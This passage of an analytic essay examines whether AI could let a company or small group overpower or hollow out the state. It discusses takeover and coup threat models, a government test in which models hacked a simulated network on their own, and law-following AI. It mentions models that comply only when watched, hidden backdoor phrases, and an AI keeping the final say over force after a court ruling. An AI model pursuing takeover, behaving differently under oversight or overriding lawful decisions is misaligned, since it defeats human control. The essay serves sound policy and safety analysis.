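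Cybersecurity offers the best evidence on whether defenders need AI. In September a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, added that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Within two months, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September. However, the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thought established security practices still worked. Defenders are under more pressure than they were a year ago, but an organisation that does the basics well probably does not yet need the world's best model to protect itself.

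### Two rules for the leading company

One safeguard would be to keep several companies level, so that no army had just one supplier. Cotra doubts this would work. Companies in a tight race have less time to make their systems safe, and it is hard to keep competitors level on purpose.

Cotra is more interested in two other rules. A company would have to let anyone buy any model it uses internally, so it could not keep its best system to itself. It would also have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, and set up internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to change this training in secret.

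Each rule addresses a risk that the other leaves. With only the first, the army could buy the best model, but the model might still act in the company's interest. A company bound only by the second could still build a long lead in secret, and everyone else would have to trust that the company's training had worked. The first rule also has an obvious drawback, because a model that can break into well-defended networks would go on sale to anyone who could pay.

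Both rules need an outside party to check compliance. The auditors promised under the White House Accord could be a start. One reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than any of this, and Thompson and Smith expect something similar.

### What a three-month lead is worth

The argument depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. Suppose that each year, AI developers need only a sixth of the computing power they needed the year before to get the same performance. A company with a three-month lead would then be 6 to the power of ¼, or about 1.6, times as efficient as a rival. The rival could make up the difference by using 1.6 times as many chips.

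If research ran ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. To make up for it, a rival would need 6 to the power of 2.5, or about 88, times as many chips, which few could obtain.

| Lead over the next company | Efficiency advantage if progress is sixfold a year | Efficiency advantage if progress is ten times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 4.5 times |
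| 3 months | 1.6 times | 88 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | about 7,800 times |

The advantage would build over about three months. On the day the leader's research speeds up, it is only 1.6 times ahead. Three months later, when its nearest rival reaches the same point and speeds up too, the leader is 88 times ahead. The ratio then stays the same for as long as both companies keep improving at the faster rate. If the leader runs into a limit, the rival catches up three months later. A government that knew what was happening inside the company would therefore have some weeks in which the gap was growing but not yet overwhelming.

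These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate of progress. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a three-month lead again means tasks about 1.6 times as long, or 83 times as long if progress is ten times faster. The institute's November 2025 estimate was eight months, which gives only 1.3 and 13 times. The revision therefore makes little difference at the ordinary pace, but it increases the advantage about sixfold in an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether research would run ten times faster, or how long it could keep up that speed.

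### Why 88 times is not a measure of military power

The calculation covers only efficiency, not how much computing power each side has. Suppose the leading company owns one chip for every ten that its rivals and the government own between them. Its AI systems can then do about a sixth as much work as everyone else's combined if its software is 1.6 times as efficient, and almost nine times as much if it is 88 times as efficient.

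*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), similarly concludes that whoever controls the first superintelligence will probably become a global dictator, whether that is a company, a democracy or a dictatorship. According to the essay, slow progress could keep power spread out if control of AI is widely distributed at every stage and each new generation is too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one. It argues that both conditions are unlikely to hold, because frontier models need supercomputers and their developers have strong reasons not to share them.

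More computation does not by itself win battles. A company might design a better drone in an afternoon, but it would still need factories, explosives and test flights. All of these take time, and a government can see most of them.

The company would also depend on the state for basic supplies. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists ways governments can restrain AI companies, including antitrust law, restrictions on chips, and control of the electricity grids that data centres need. An ordinary company could do little about a power cut. But if the army's defences ran on models in the same data centres, cutting the power would disarm the government, so it might no longer dare to use its most effective weapon against the company.

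A company that could hack into military systems might also be able to take over existing weapons, without needing factories to build its own.

### Forethought's route to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, published unfinished in January 2026, takes a similar argument further. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. The first project to build it would have to decide whose instructions it follows. The simplest choice would be to give the project's governing board the final say, including the power to change the system's rules. By default, the board would then also control every later system the first one helped build.

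If a large enough intelligence explosion followed, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Forethought defines as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. The project could still choose to share power, for example by publishing its models or handing them to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to. In that sense it would have become a world government, even though nobody had set one up.

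Forethought describes this scenario as speculative. The outcome depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, how far the project can manage without outside help, and who runs it. A private company is the least likely to succeed because its government starts with far more physical force, can monitor the company, and can seize it once the danger becomes clear.

A government that ran the project would face no such check at home. Other countries might threaten war or cut off chipmaking supplies to get access to the models. A group of governments running the project together would be even harder to resist, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer rivals outside.

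Forethought's reason for discounting companies is good as long as the government can monitor the company effectively and its army can fight without the company's help. Cotra describes how the army could come to depend on the company, and a company could weaken the monitoring by keeping its best model secret. Still, the company would have to get through a period in which the state could send in the police. A company is therefore much less likely to defeat its own government than a government is to defeat foreign ones with the help of a company it controls.

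Forethought prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies. It argues that companies have no experience governing political power, and that a chief executive could become a dictator by outwitting or ignoring the board. The coalition's voting rules would be temporary, and excluded countries would get large benefits and credible promises that nobody would violate their sovereignty. Without such promises, these countries might steal the models or attack the project before it was finished.

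### The hacking test of December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, is the best recent evidence on how well AI can break into other people's systems. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Earlier test networks had a way in deliberately built for models to find, but this one did not. The institute spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

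OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took under five and a half hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before in its test networks. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

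The conditions favoured the attackers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards. The lack of safeguards matters less here than it would for ordinary users, because a company could switch off its own model's safeguards to use it against a state. The lack of a security team matters more, because an army would have people watching its networks and trying to shut intruders out.

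The arithmetic above assumes smooth progress, but the success rate in this test rose from zero to 100% of completed runs within a few model releases. If an army's networks behaved like Zero Energy, a lead of one model generation could determine whether an attacker got in at all. Other tests show more gradual gains. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

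Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The December test supports that warning. But all three models tested came from OpenAI, so the test does not show how far ahead of its rivals any company is.

### How close the developers are

The evidence from 2026 mostly shows small gaps between the leading companies. In the spring, the UK institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Each company also found cryptographic weaknesses on its own. If one had been far ahead, it would probably have been the only one to find any.

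Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind either. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long they take to match scores that private models reached earlier. On 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months in September, when private models held the top four places in one ranking and open models the next four. Mozilla favours open models, but its figure is close to other estimates.

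The estimated lag is somewhat longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives its estimate in the title. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a UK estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten. The AI Security Institute cautions that these figures do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

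Open-weight models give a government something to fall back on if the leading company turns against it. Their makers cannot withdraw them, and an army could run one on its own servers without a supplier's help. Criminals and hostile states can also use them.

How good a fallback open-weight models are depends on the pace of progress. At the sixfold rate, a 93-day lag amounts to a factor of about 1.6, which an army with enough chips could make up for. If progress were ten times faster and open-weight models stayed 93 days behind, the factor would be nearly 100, but a chart of the lag in days would not show the change. Today's small gaps therefore show that no company could overpower a major state at present, but they are weak evidence about an intelligence explosion. A better warning sign would be a growing difference in what the models can do, such as the length of the tasks they can complete.

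Figures for published models also exclude anything the companies have not released. The cryptographic weaknesses came from unreleased models, and outsiders cannot tell how far each company's internal research is ahead of its public products.

### Defeating an army and governing a country

A reader who replied to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* objected that military superiority has often failed to bring political control. The United States was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but could not turn that strength into stable government. Running a society takes cooperation from many people. The reader also doubted that a company's staff would stay loyal during an illegitimate seizure of power. Employees could leak, refuse to work, or sabotage the plan.

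This fits Weber's point that a state exists only as long as people keep acting in certain ways, but the American wars are an imperfect precedent. The United States could withdraw, and it eventually left Vietnam and Afghanistan, partly because voters were tired of the wars. It also relied on local soldiers and officials, many of whom had little faith in the governments they served. A company with reliable machines would need fewer such people, lose fewer lives, and have no voters to answer to. If AI systems had taken over most of the work inside the company, fewer employees could sabotage it.

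The objection is stronger against the claim that a company could replace a state than against the claim that it could overpower one. Breaking a government's control over force is easier than getting tens of millions of people to pay taxes, obey courts and accept decisions about who belongs. A company might break that control but fail to win the population's compliance, leaving the territory with no effective ruler.

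A company might also not want to govern. Singh and Reuel quote Susana Coroado, who argued in 2023 that large technology companies will probably not replace states, because their economic power is not necessarily aimed at political power or able to replace it. Coroado thinks such companies may instead capture political power, subdue it, or at times ignore it. A company that could overrule the government whenever the company's interests were at stake would still have the final say in Weber's sense, even if it left everything else to ministers.

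### Companies that had armies

Companies have ruled territory and commanded soldiers before. Historians call them company-states, and the largest was the English East India Company, which Queen Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade in the Indian Ocean. *The AI Raj* describes its original powers as narrow, covering trading posts, negotiations with local rulers and the defence of commercial interests. In 1661 a new charter let the Company make war on non-Christian rulers. Its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and by 1765 it was collecting taxes from about 20 million people and enforcing payment with its own army. In the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

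The British state took all this back in stages, usually after a crisis. When the Company nearly went bankrupt, Parliament lent it money and in 1773 placed its government in India under closer supervision. In 1784, Parliament put the Company's political decisions under a government board. After many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, Parliament transferred its territory and army to the Crown. Some of the Company's European soldiers protested being transferred without their consent, and thousands took their discharge, but they did not fight to keep the Company in power.

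The Hudson's Bay Company, a fur-trading business, received similar powers on paper. Its charter of 1670 gave it a vast territory in what is now Canada, with the right to make laws, build forts and send out armed ships. It never had much of an army. A French squadron took two of its main posts in 1782 almost without a fight. In 1869 the Company agreed to surrender its territory for £300,000 and some land, and Canada took over the next year. The Métis of the Red River settlement, people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, resisted the transfer, and British and Canadian troops, rather than the Company's own, went to impose order.

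In both cases the company got its right to use force from a state and lost it to that state without a war between them. This fits The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, which notes that most scholars saw company rule as an early phase of empire that governments later took over. Parliament had power over the East India Company because its directors, shareholders and much of its wealth were in Britain, and because the company needed Parliament to renew its charter. The American government has similar power over an AI company whose offices, executives and data centres are in the United States.

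The East India Company overpowered other states, including Bengal and later Mysore, while remaining subordinate to Britain. An American AI company could likewise obey the US government and still dominate a country that had no comparable technology, perhaps with US encouragement.

The introduction to *Die »Tech-Bros« wollen allein regieren*, by the legal scholar Katharina Pistor (2026), also likens the way Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg would rule to colonialism. In *The Tech Brotherhood Wants Sovereignty*, Pistor (2026) argues that a small group of technology leaders has openly set out to replace the state, and that their new form of sovereignty allows more intrusive control than most states can manage.

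The comparison with colonial companies works well for people who have no say in a company's decisions that affect them. Indian taxpayers could not vote for the East India Company's directors, and most people who use an American AI system have no vote in the United States and no shares in the company. The comparison works less well as a prediction that companies will defeat their own governments, since the colonial companies lost to theirs. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) also compares technology oligarchs with early chartered corporations, but stresses that some of the oligarchs' means of control are new.

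An AI company could be harder to subdue than the East India Company for two reasons. The East India Company's soldiers could accept a new master, but a model trained to obey only its company's chief executive might not. Parliament also had 93 years between the East India Company's takeover of Bengal's taxes and the transfer of its army, while an intelligence explosion might leave a government with only months.

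### The lead that would settle the matter

A company with one chip for every ten that everyone else has would need software more than ten times as efficient as theirs before its AI systems could do more work than all the others combined. With efficiency growing sixfold a year, this would take a lead of about 15 months. If progress were ten times faster, a lead of less than seven weeks would be enough. The leading companies seem to be a few months apart, which is far too little at the first pace but enough at the second.

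The company would also have to keep its lead until the government could no longer stop it by ordinary means, such as arresting its executives or cutting off its electricity. Governments can move quickly when they feel threatened, as Hegseth did when he gave Anthropic three days to comply. A lead of a few weeks might be enough if the company could take over the state's own weapons by hacking, but it would probably need a lead of years if it had to build its own power stations and weapons factories, which it could hardly hide.

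Even a long lead in one decisive weapon may not be enough to overpower a rival state. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb. American leaders had few bombs at first and did not want another war. A company with a superintelligence might be less limited, since it could use the system for defence, espionage and persuasion as well as attack.

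On these rough figures, a company would overpower its own state if its AI systems could do more work than all others combined for a year or more and the government did not seize the company during that time. A lead of a few weeks would be enough only if the company could also capture the state's weapons. Neither condition seems to hold in December 2026.

A harder version of the Zero Energy test would give better evidence. The UK institute could have a security team defend the network with the best model from a rival company while the leading company's best internal model attacked. The test would need the internal model because a company that planned to use its lead against a state would have no reason to release its best model. If the defenders usually kept the attacker out, a government could protect itself by buying from rivals, and Cotra's argument would fail because the army would have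 more than one adequate supplier. If the attacker kept winning even after the rivals had released their next models, the government would have good reason to worry.

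## The view that AI could take over the state from within

AI could push people out of government without anyone planning it, if officials kept giving it work because it was faster or cheaper than their staff. This would not require a company to have a large lead over its rivals, as overpowering a government would. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that many small decisions of this kind could permanently end people's influence over the state. The monopoly on force would survive, perhaps stronger than before, but the people who nominally held it would no longer decide how to use it.

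### What states need from their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues think the state's dependence on its citizens may do more than elections to make it serve them. This dependence is easy to overlook because no state has ever done without its people. Citizens earn the income that the government taxes, staff the police and the army, and write and apply the laws. Even dictators need guards and clerks, which gives them some reason for restraint. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence pushed states towards more representative institutions. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

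AI could replace citizens in each of these roles. If it did most of the work in the economy, governments would get most of their revenue from the profits it generated and have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and productive.

A government that relies on human police and soldiers cannot treat their families and neighbours too badly, and individual soldiers can refuse an order. Neither restraint applies to machines, and AI surveillance might also let a government stop a protest before it started.

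Officials and judges use discretion when they apply a rule to a person. If AI drafted statutes and decided cases, the law could become so complicated that people would need AI to understand it.

Governments would have strong reasons to give these jobs to AI. AI staff cost less, work all night and do not take bribes or build up rival centres of power. A country that kept human staff might also fall behind one that replaced them, so even a government that saw the danger might feel it had no choice.

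Life under such a government could be pleasant for a long time, with less crime and better public services. Ministers would still sign the laws, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant. AI would then be running the institution without anyone having broken a rule. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a much worse version, in which the state pursues its own survival and treats its citizens as a nuisance or a threat.

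Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would only move the problem if it tried to correct the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them.

### What oil states show

Proponents of this view offer the rentier state as the nearest precedent. Such a state gets its revenue from oil or another resource instead of taxing its people. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded by a few AI companies would be in a similar position.

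Norway was an established democracy when it struck oil in the North Sea in 1969 and has remained one, so resource money does not by itself destroy democratic institutions. But Norway also kept taxing wages, and its government still needs people to work.

Iran is more instructive. The Shah had plenty of oil money and a large, well-equipped army, but his regime fell in 1979 after oil workers went on strike and the army declared itself neutral. Oil had made him less dependent on taxpayers, but he still needed oil workers and soldiers. A ruler with capable enough machines might need neither group. If so, the danger is greater than the history of oil states suggests. But that history is also weak evidence for the danger, because no oil state has ever been able to do without its people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers all at once.

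### Did mass armies support democracy?

A more specific version of the point about soldiers is that democracy rises and falls with the weapons of the day. The essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* lists this as one of three standard explanations for the rise of democracy, alongside democracies' ability to raise more tax and to change rulers without civil war. In the Middle Ages, highly trained armoured horsemen dominated the battlefield, and aristocracies were better than democracies at supplying them. Guns made numbers matter again, so a knight in his castle could no longer reliably put down a peasant revolt or stop Napoleon's mass army. The essay suggests that cheap smart weapons may now mean a state's military strength no longer depends on its popularity.

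Some history fits this quite well. Athens, the first state known for certain to have been a democracy, relied on warships that needed skilled rowers. One reader of the essay points out that the rowers were mostly middle- and lower-class men. Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote in February 1918, while its conscript army was still fighting in France.

Other cases fit poorly with a link between mass armies and democracy. Another reader notes that longbowmen and pikemen were challenging mounted knights by about 1200 and had clearly succeeded by 1500, yet democracy had not followed. Prussia made military service compulsory in 1814 but weighted votes by the tax a man paid until 1918. The Soviet Union fielded one of the largest conscript armies in history but was not a democracy. Conversely, democracy survived in Costa Rica after it abolished its army in 1948 and in the United States after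 it ended the draft in 1973.

Mass armies therefore do not always produce democracy, and democracy can survive without them for at least a few decades. A reader's alternative theory explains this better. It holds that ordinary people gain power when the best soldiers come from a group that is too large to satisfy without a vote, and educated and wealthy enough to organise. Athenian infantrymen, who bought their own armour, fit this description, but Prussian conscripts do not. On this theory, the effect of AI depends on how people use it in war. An army that needs many skilled drone pilots would have to keep them content, while an army that runs on one company's model would mainly have to please that company's executives and engineers.

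The essay's readers argue longest about what happens after the fighting. One maintains that a government facing mass protest is in effect occupying its own country, and that no number of robots can protect mines and factories from a truly hostile population unless the government is willing to kill or expel everyone. The reply is that a government with automated mines and factories needs the land more than the people. The military argument therefore depends on the economic one, because if machines cannot do most of the work, killing the population would ruin the economy and the government would still have that reason to hold back.

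### An order to fire on a crowd

In a hypothetical case, a president who has lost an election orders a battalion of 600 soldiers to clear protesters from a square by shooting at them. The order succeeds if at least 400 soldiers fire. Sixty would refuse whatever anyone else did. Another 90 would refuse if they saw at least 50 others refusing, and a further 120 would refuse if they saw at least 140.

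The 60 soldiers who refuse outright bring in the 90, and those 150 bring in the 120. In the end 270 refuse and only 330 fire, so the order fails, even though nine in ten soldiers were ready to obey at the start. If only 40 had refused outright, nobody would have joined them and 560 would have fired. The president can't know beforehand whether 40 or 60 will refuse outright. Much of the protection comes from this uncertainty, because a president who might face a mutiny has a good reason not to give the order.

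Armies ordered to suppress protests have sometimes refused and sometimes obeyed. In Petrograd in 1917, troops fired on crowds one day and mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within a week. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but the army went in without him and killed at least hundreds of people.

If the soldiers were replaced with 600 armed drones that all ran the same model, then given the same order in the same situation, either all of them would fire or none would. The president could remove the uncertainty that protected the crowd by having engineers test the model on simulated crowds and retrain it if it refused to fire.

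People could still stop the shooting if the drones could not fly without them. Suppose 20 technicians and engineers are indispensable, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If further automation cuts the number to three, the chance rises to 86%, and the president could probably pick three who were more loyal than average.

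### Coups with very few conspirators

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the general version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this need, so a few people, or even one, might take over a country. The plotters could be politicians, generals or the heads of an AI company.

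Unlike gradual disempowerment, which could leave nobody with the final say, a coup of this kind would leave a human in charge, so in Weber's terms the state would have a new and smaller leadership. But such a coup could lead to gradual disempowerment. A dictator who had dismissed most of the human officials would have few people left to check the AI systems' advice, and might end up as dependent on those systems as any elected minister.

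### AI that refuses illegal orders

When one model controls a whole force, much depends on how its makers trained it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, propose requiring any AI agents a government uses for surveillance, prosecution, policing or prisons to refuse to break core constitutional and criminal laws. They call agents trained only for loyalty "AI henchmen".

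O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's main example comes from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, where she imagined a president ordering SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but the threat of prison would not deter AI agents. The two also worry about less visible abuses, such as AI tax inspectors that pick the government's opponents for audits and leave no record of the decision.

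*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. Laws at present impose duties only on people and on organisations that act through people, so an AI agent cannot break one. Current models can read statutes in ordinary language, so programmers would not have to translate each law into code, as earlier writers assumed. Making the developer or user pay for harm afterwards would help less in government than elsewhere, since legal immunities often protect officials and the state. Congress could instead fund only those government AI agents that pass a test of obedience to the law before deployment.

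The most serious technical doubt, raised in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), is whether developers can make a model's legal compliance last. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that an agent might obey the law only while someone was watching. A developer could also hide a phrase in the model that switched off its compliance. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legislators wrote existing laws for human beings. Acts that are harmless when one person does them may cause damage when a billion fast agents do them, and it is unclear what it means for an AI agent to have criminal intent. By May 2026, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, were describing such AI as "plausibly desirable", a more cautious wording than "must".

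A further difficulty is Weber's question of who has the final say. Suppose the drones refuse to fire because the model judges the order illegal, and the president's lawyers disagree. If the drones wait for a court and obey its ruling, the court has the final say and the state has merely delegated a task. If they still refuse after the court upholds the order, the model has the final say over force, which is what Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting. If they accept the opinion of the president's lawyers, the safeguard would do very little. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list a version of this problem among their open questions, because American presidents claim authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

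The proposal would probably work best against a sudden coup, since the plotters would have to break the constitution to succeed. A ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law first. The proposal offers almost no protection against gradual disempowerment, in which every step may be legal.

### The narrow corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, are less certain which way AI will push governments. They borrow Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's image of free societies living in a narrow corridor. The state has to be strong enough to keep order and provide services, while society has to be strong enough to restrain it. On one side is a "despotic Leviathan" that crushes its citizens, and on the other an "absent Leviathan" too weak to protect them. AI could help a government watch everyone, or it could give private groups abilities no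 government can keep up with.

Proponents of this view expect AI to change government through three channels. The first is decisions inside agencies. Once AI is better and cheaper than officials at most tasks, they expect agencies to give it those tasks by default and the remaining staff to supervise. This could make government fairer. For example, American tax authorities audit a high proportion of the poor families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because crude software can handle only their simple returns. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

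AI could also make government harsher. Bullock and colleagues suggest that many laws are tolerable only while officials enforce them with some leniency, which may be lost when software makes every small offence visible. They cite a 2022 case in which American regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which human drivers often do and police usually let pass.

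AI could also change the structure of government by replacing an agency in which thousands of officials decide cases with a single system. A few people at the top would run that system unless its designers deliberately spread control around. However, Bullock and colleagues also think AI might carry out the wishes of elected politicians more faithfully than human officials do. A minister with diligent AI staff might escape the dependence on permanent officials that Weber described, provided the minister could still judge the quality of the work.

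Finally, AI could change how citizens tell the government what they want. Researchers have experimented with "digital twins", models that predict how a particular person would vote. Bullock and colleagues suggest that if your twin represented your interests correctly in 99% of cases, it would be reasonable to let it stand in for you when you lacked time or knowledge. Whether that is reasonable depends on which cases the twin gets wrong. If ten million twins vote and 1% of them err at random, the mistakes mostly cancel out. If all the errors favour one side, 100,000 votes switch to that side, which shifts the margin by two percentage points, enough to decide many elections. Whoever trained the twins would then have considerable power over the result.

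Errors of this kind would be particularly hard to correct. When a government delegates too much to software inside an agency, voters can elect another government to take the work back, but not if the software has also distorted the vote.

### Can a bureaucracy do without people?

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the idea of a government without people in it. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) defines a social technology as a systematic way of reorganising relations among human beings, and counts markets, bureaucracies and democracy as earlier examples. In their view, a language model connects its user to the many people who wrote the text it learned from, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) had already argued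 that it is a mistake to think of such models primarily as intelligent agents.

If they are right, it is misleading to say that AI runs the ministry, because some people would be using AI to govern others. It would make more sense to ask who those people are.

In his summary, *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell complains that writers who focus on AGI treat bureaucracy as a matter of centralised coordination. He thinks this mistake helped inspire DOGE, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. O'Keefe and colleagues quote an official who told the Washington Post in February 2025 that DOGE's end goal was "replacing the human workforce with machines".

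Both sides appeal to Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations cope with the limits of human attention and memory. Bullock and colleagues infer that AI, which has much looser limits, could make bureaucracy work far better. Farrell and Shalizi combine Simon with Charles Lindblom, who described policy as emerging when groups with different aims adjust to one another. When a council is deciding whether to build a bypass, for example, a model can forecast the traffic, but no amount of computing will show whether the commuters' time matters more than the villagers' quiet. On this view, much of officials' work is brokering settlements among people, and faster computing does not bring those people to agree.

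Kulveit and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. They argue that the damage can come from people and institutions following ordinary incentives, even if AI systems have no aims of their own. The bypass dispute may have no correct answer, but if the council always adopts the model's recommendation and the villagers give up objecting, the recommendation settles it. Farrell and Shalizi also wrote in May that language models produce texts that "loosely approximate human reasoning", which already seems too dismissive a description of the OpenAI models that broke into the simulated network Zero Energy.

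However, their point about politics does not depend on how capable the models are. It also usefully corrects talk of AI "taking over", because for now people always choose the model, write its instructions and can switch it off. If power moves to that small group of people, the result will look more like the coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear than like rule by machines.

### Are states already artificial agents?

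The political theorist David Runciman thinks people handed power to artificial agents long ago. States and companies own property, make promises, go to war or go bankrupt, and can outlive the people who work for them. Hobbes called the state an "artificial man" in 1651. On this view, AI would change only the degree to which the state is artificial.

*The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2024) makes a similar comparison in more detail. States combine many different minds to do things no individual could, much as a superintelligence made of many AI systems might. They also have some of the faults people fear in such a system. Officials pursue their own goals at their superiors' expense, and states with different aims tend to gather power, because power is useful for almost any aim. People have learned to restrain states, for instance through checks and balances, and might restrain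 AI in similar ways.

But those restraints have worked through people inside the state. Checks and balances depend on judges who will rule against the government and officers who will obey the judges. Citizens won many of their rights through strikes, tax revolts and mutinies, which worked because the state needed their labour, taxes and military service. The 2024 paper itself warns that computing could destabilise the international order by reducing the number of people involved in a state's decisions.

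Runciman may be right that the change is one of degree, but the degree matters a good deal. In the drone example, the chance of a massacre more than doubled when the number of indispensable people fell from 20 to three. If that number fell to zero, no one inside the state could stop the order by refusing it, which has not been true of any state so far.

### What to watch for

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex legislation is, how large a role AI has in courts, policymaking and the security services, and whether ordinary democratic methods still change what governments do. Legislative complexity is probably the least useful of these measures, since tax codes grew for decades without AI.

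Government revenue would be easier to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If it fell to 30% and taxes on AI profits filled the gap, the comparison with oil states would start to apply. If it stays near 60% while AI becomes much more capable, governments will still depend on workers' taxes, and a large part of the argument will have failed.

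The test inside agencies is whether officials still exercise judgement. Counting how often they overrule AI is not enough, because a low figure could mean that the AI is usually right. An agency could instead insert deliberate errors into the recommendations and see how many its staff catch. Existing systems already give some reason for concern. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six surveillance, policing and other government systems in countries including the United States and China. They found features that help authoritarian rule in democracies and autocracies alike, though they had expected these features to differ sharply between regimes. One was that users did not follow the procedures for human oversight, which made the oversight worthless.

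A government could also test whether it can take work back from AI by running a benefits office or a court registry without it for a week. An office that failed the test would no longer be delegating, because it could not take the work back. For armed forces, the equivalent measure is the smallest number of people whose refusal would stop an operation. Governments will not want to publish this number, but a legislature could require them to keep it above some minimum. It could also have outside experts test whether military models obey plainly illegal orders.

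If governments that automated their agencies kept having to rehire people to deal with appeals, exceptions and angry residents, that would suggest Farrell and Shalizi are right that bureaucracy consists of relations among people. An agency that ran well for ten years with almost no staff would be strong evidence against them, though residents might by then have stopped reporting problems.

Elections offer the most direct test of this view. A party will probably win office eventually on a promise to take some important task away from AI. If it keeps the promise and the task stays with people, voters still control the state. If governments in several countries try this and give up because the work is too complicated or a rival country would gain an advantage, Kulveit and colleagues will have been largely right.

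## The view that no single body will hold the monopoly

AI could also break up the monopoly on force so that nobody holds it. Some writers fear this because they think cheap weapons will let small groups defy governments. Others find it appealing because they think people could buy protection and justice from competing providers, as they buy insurance now.

### Drones and the end of safe territory

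In *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (The New Atlantis, spring 2026), Stephen Sims expects parts of the world to lose the monopoly through collapse. Governments used to assume that bases and power stations far from the border were safe, because an attacking army weakens as it advances, as Napoleon's did in Russia. Sims thinks two attacks in June 2025 ended that assumption.

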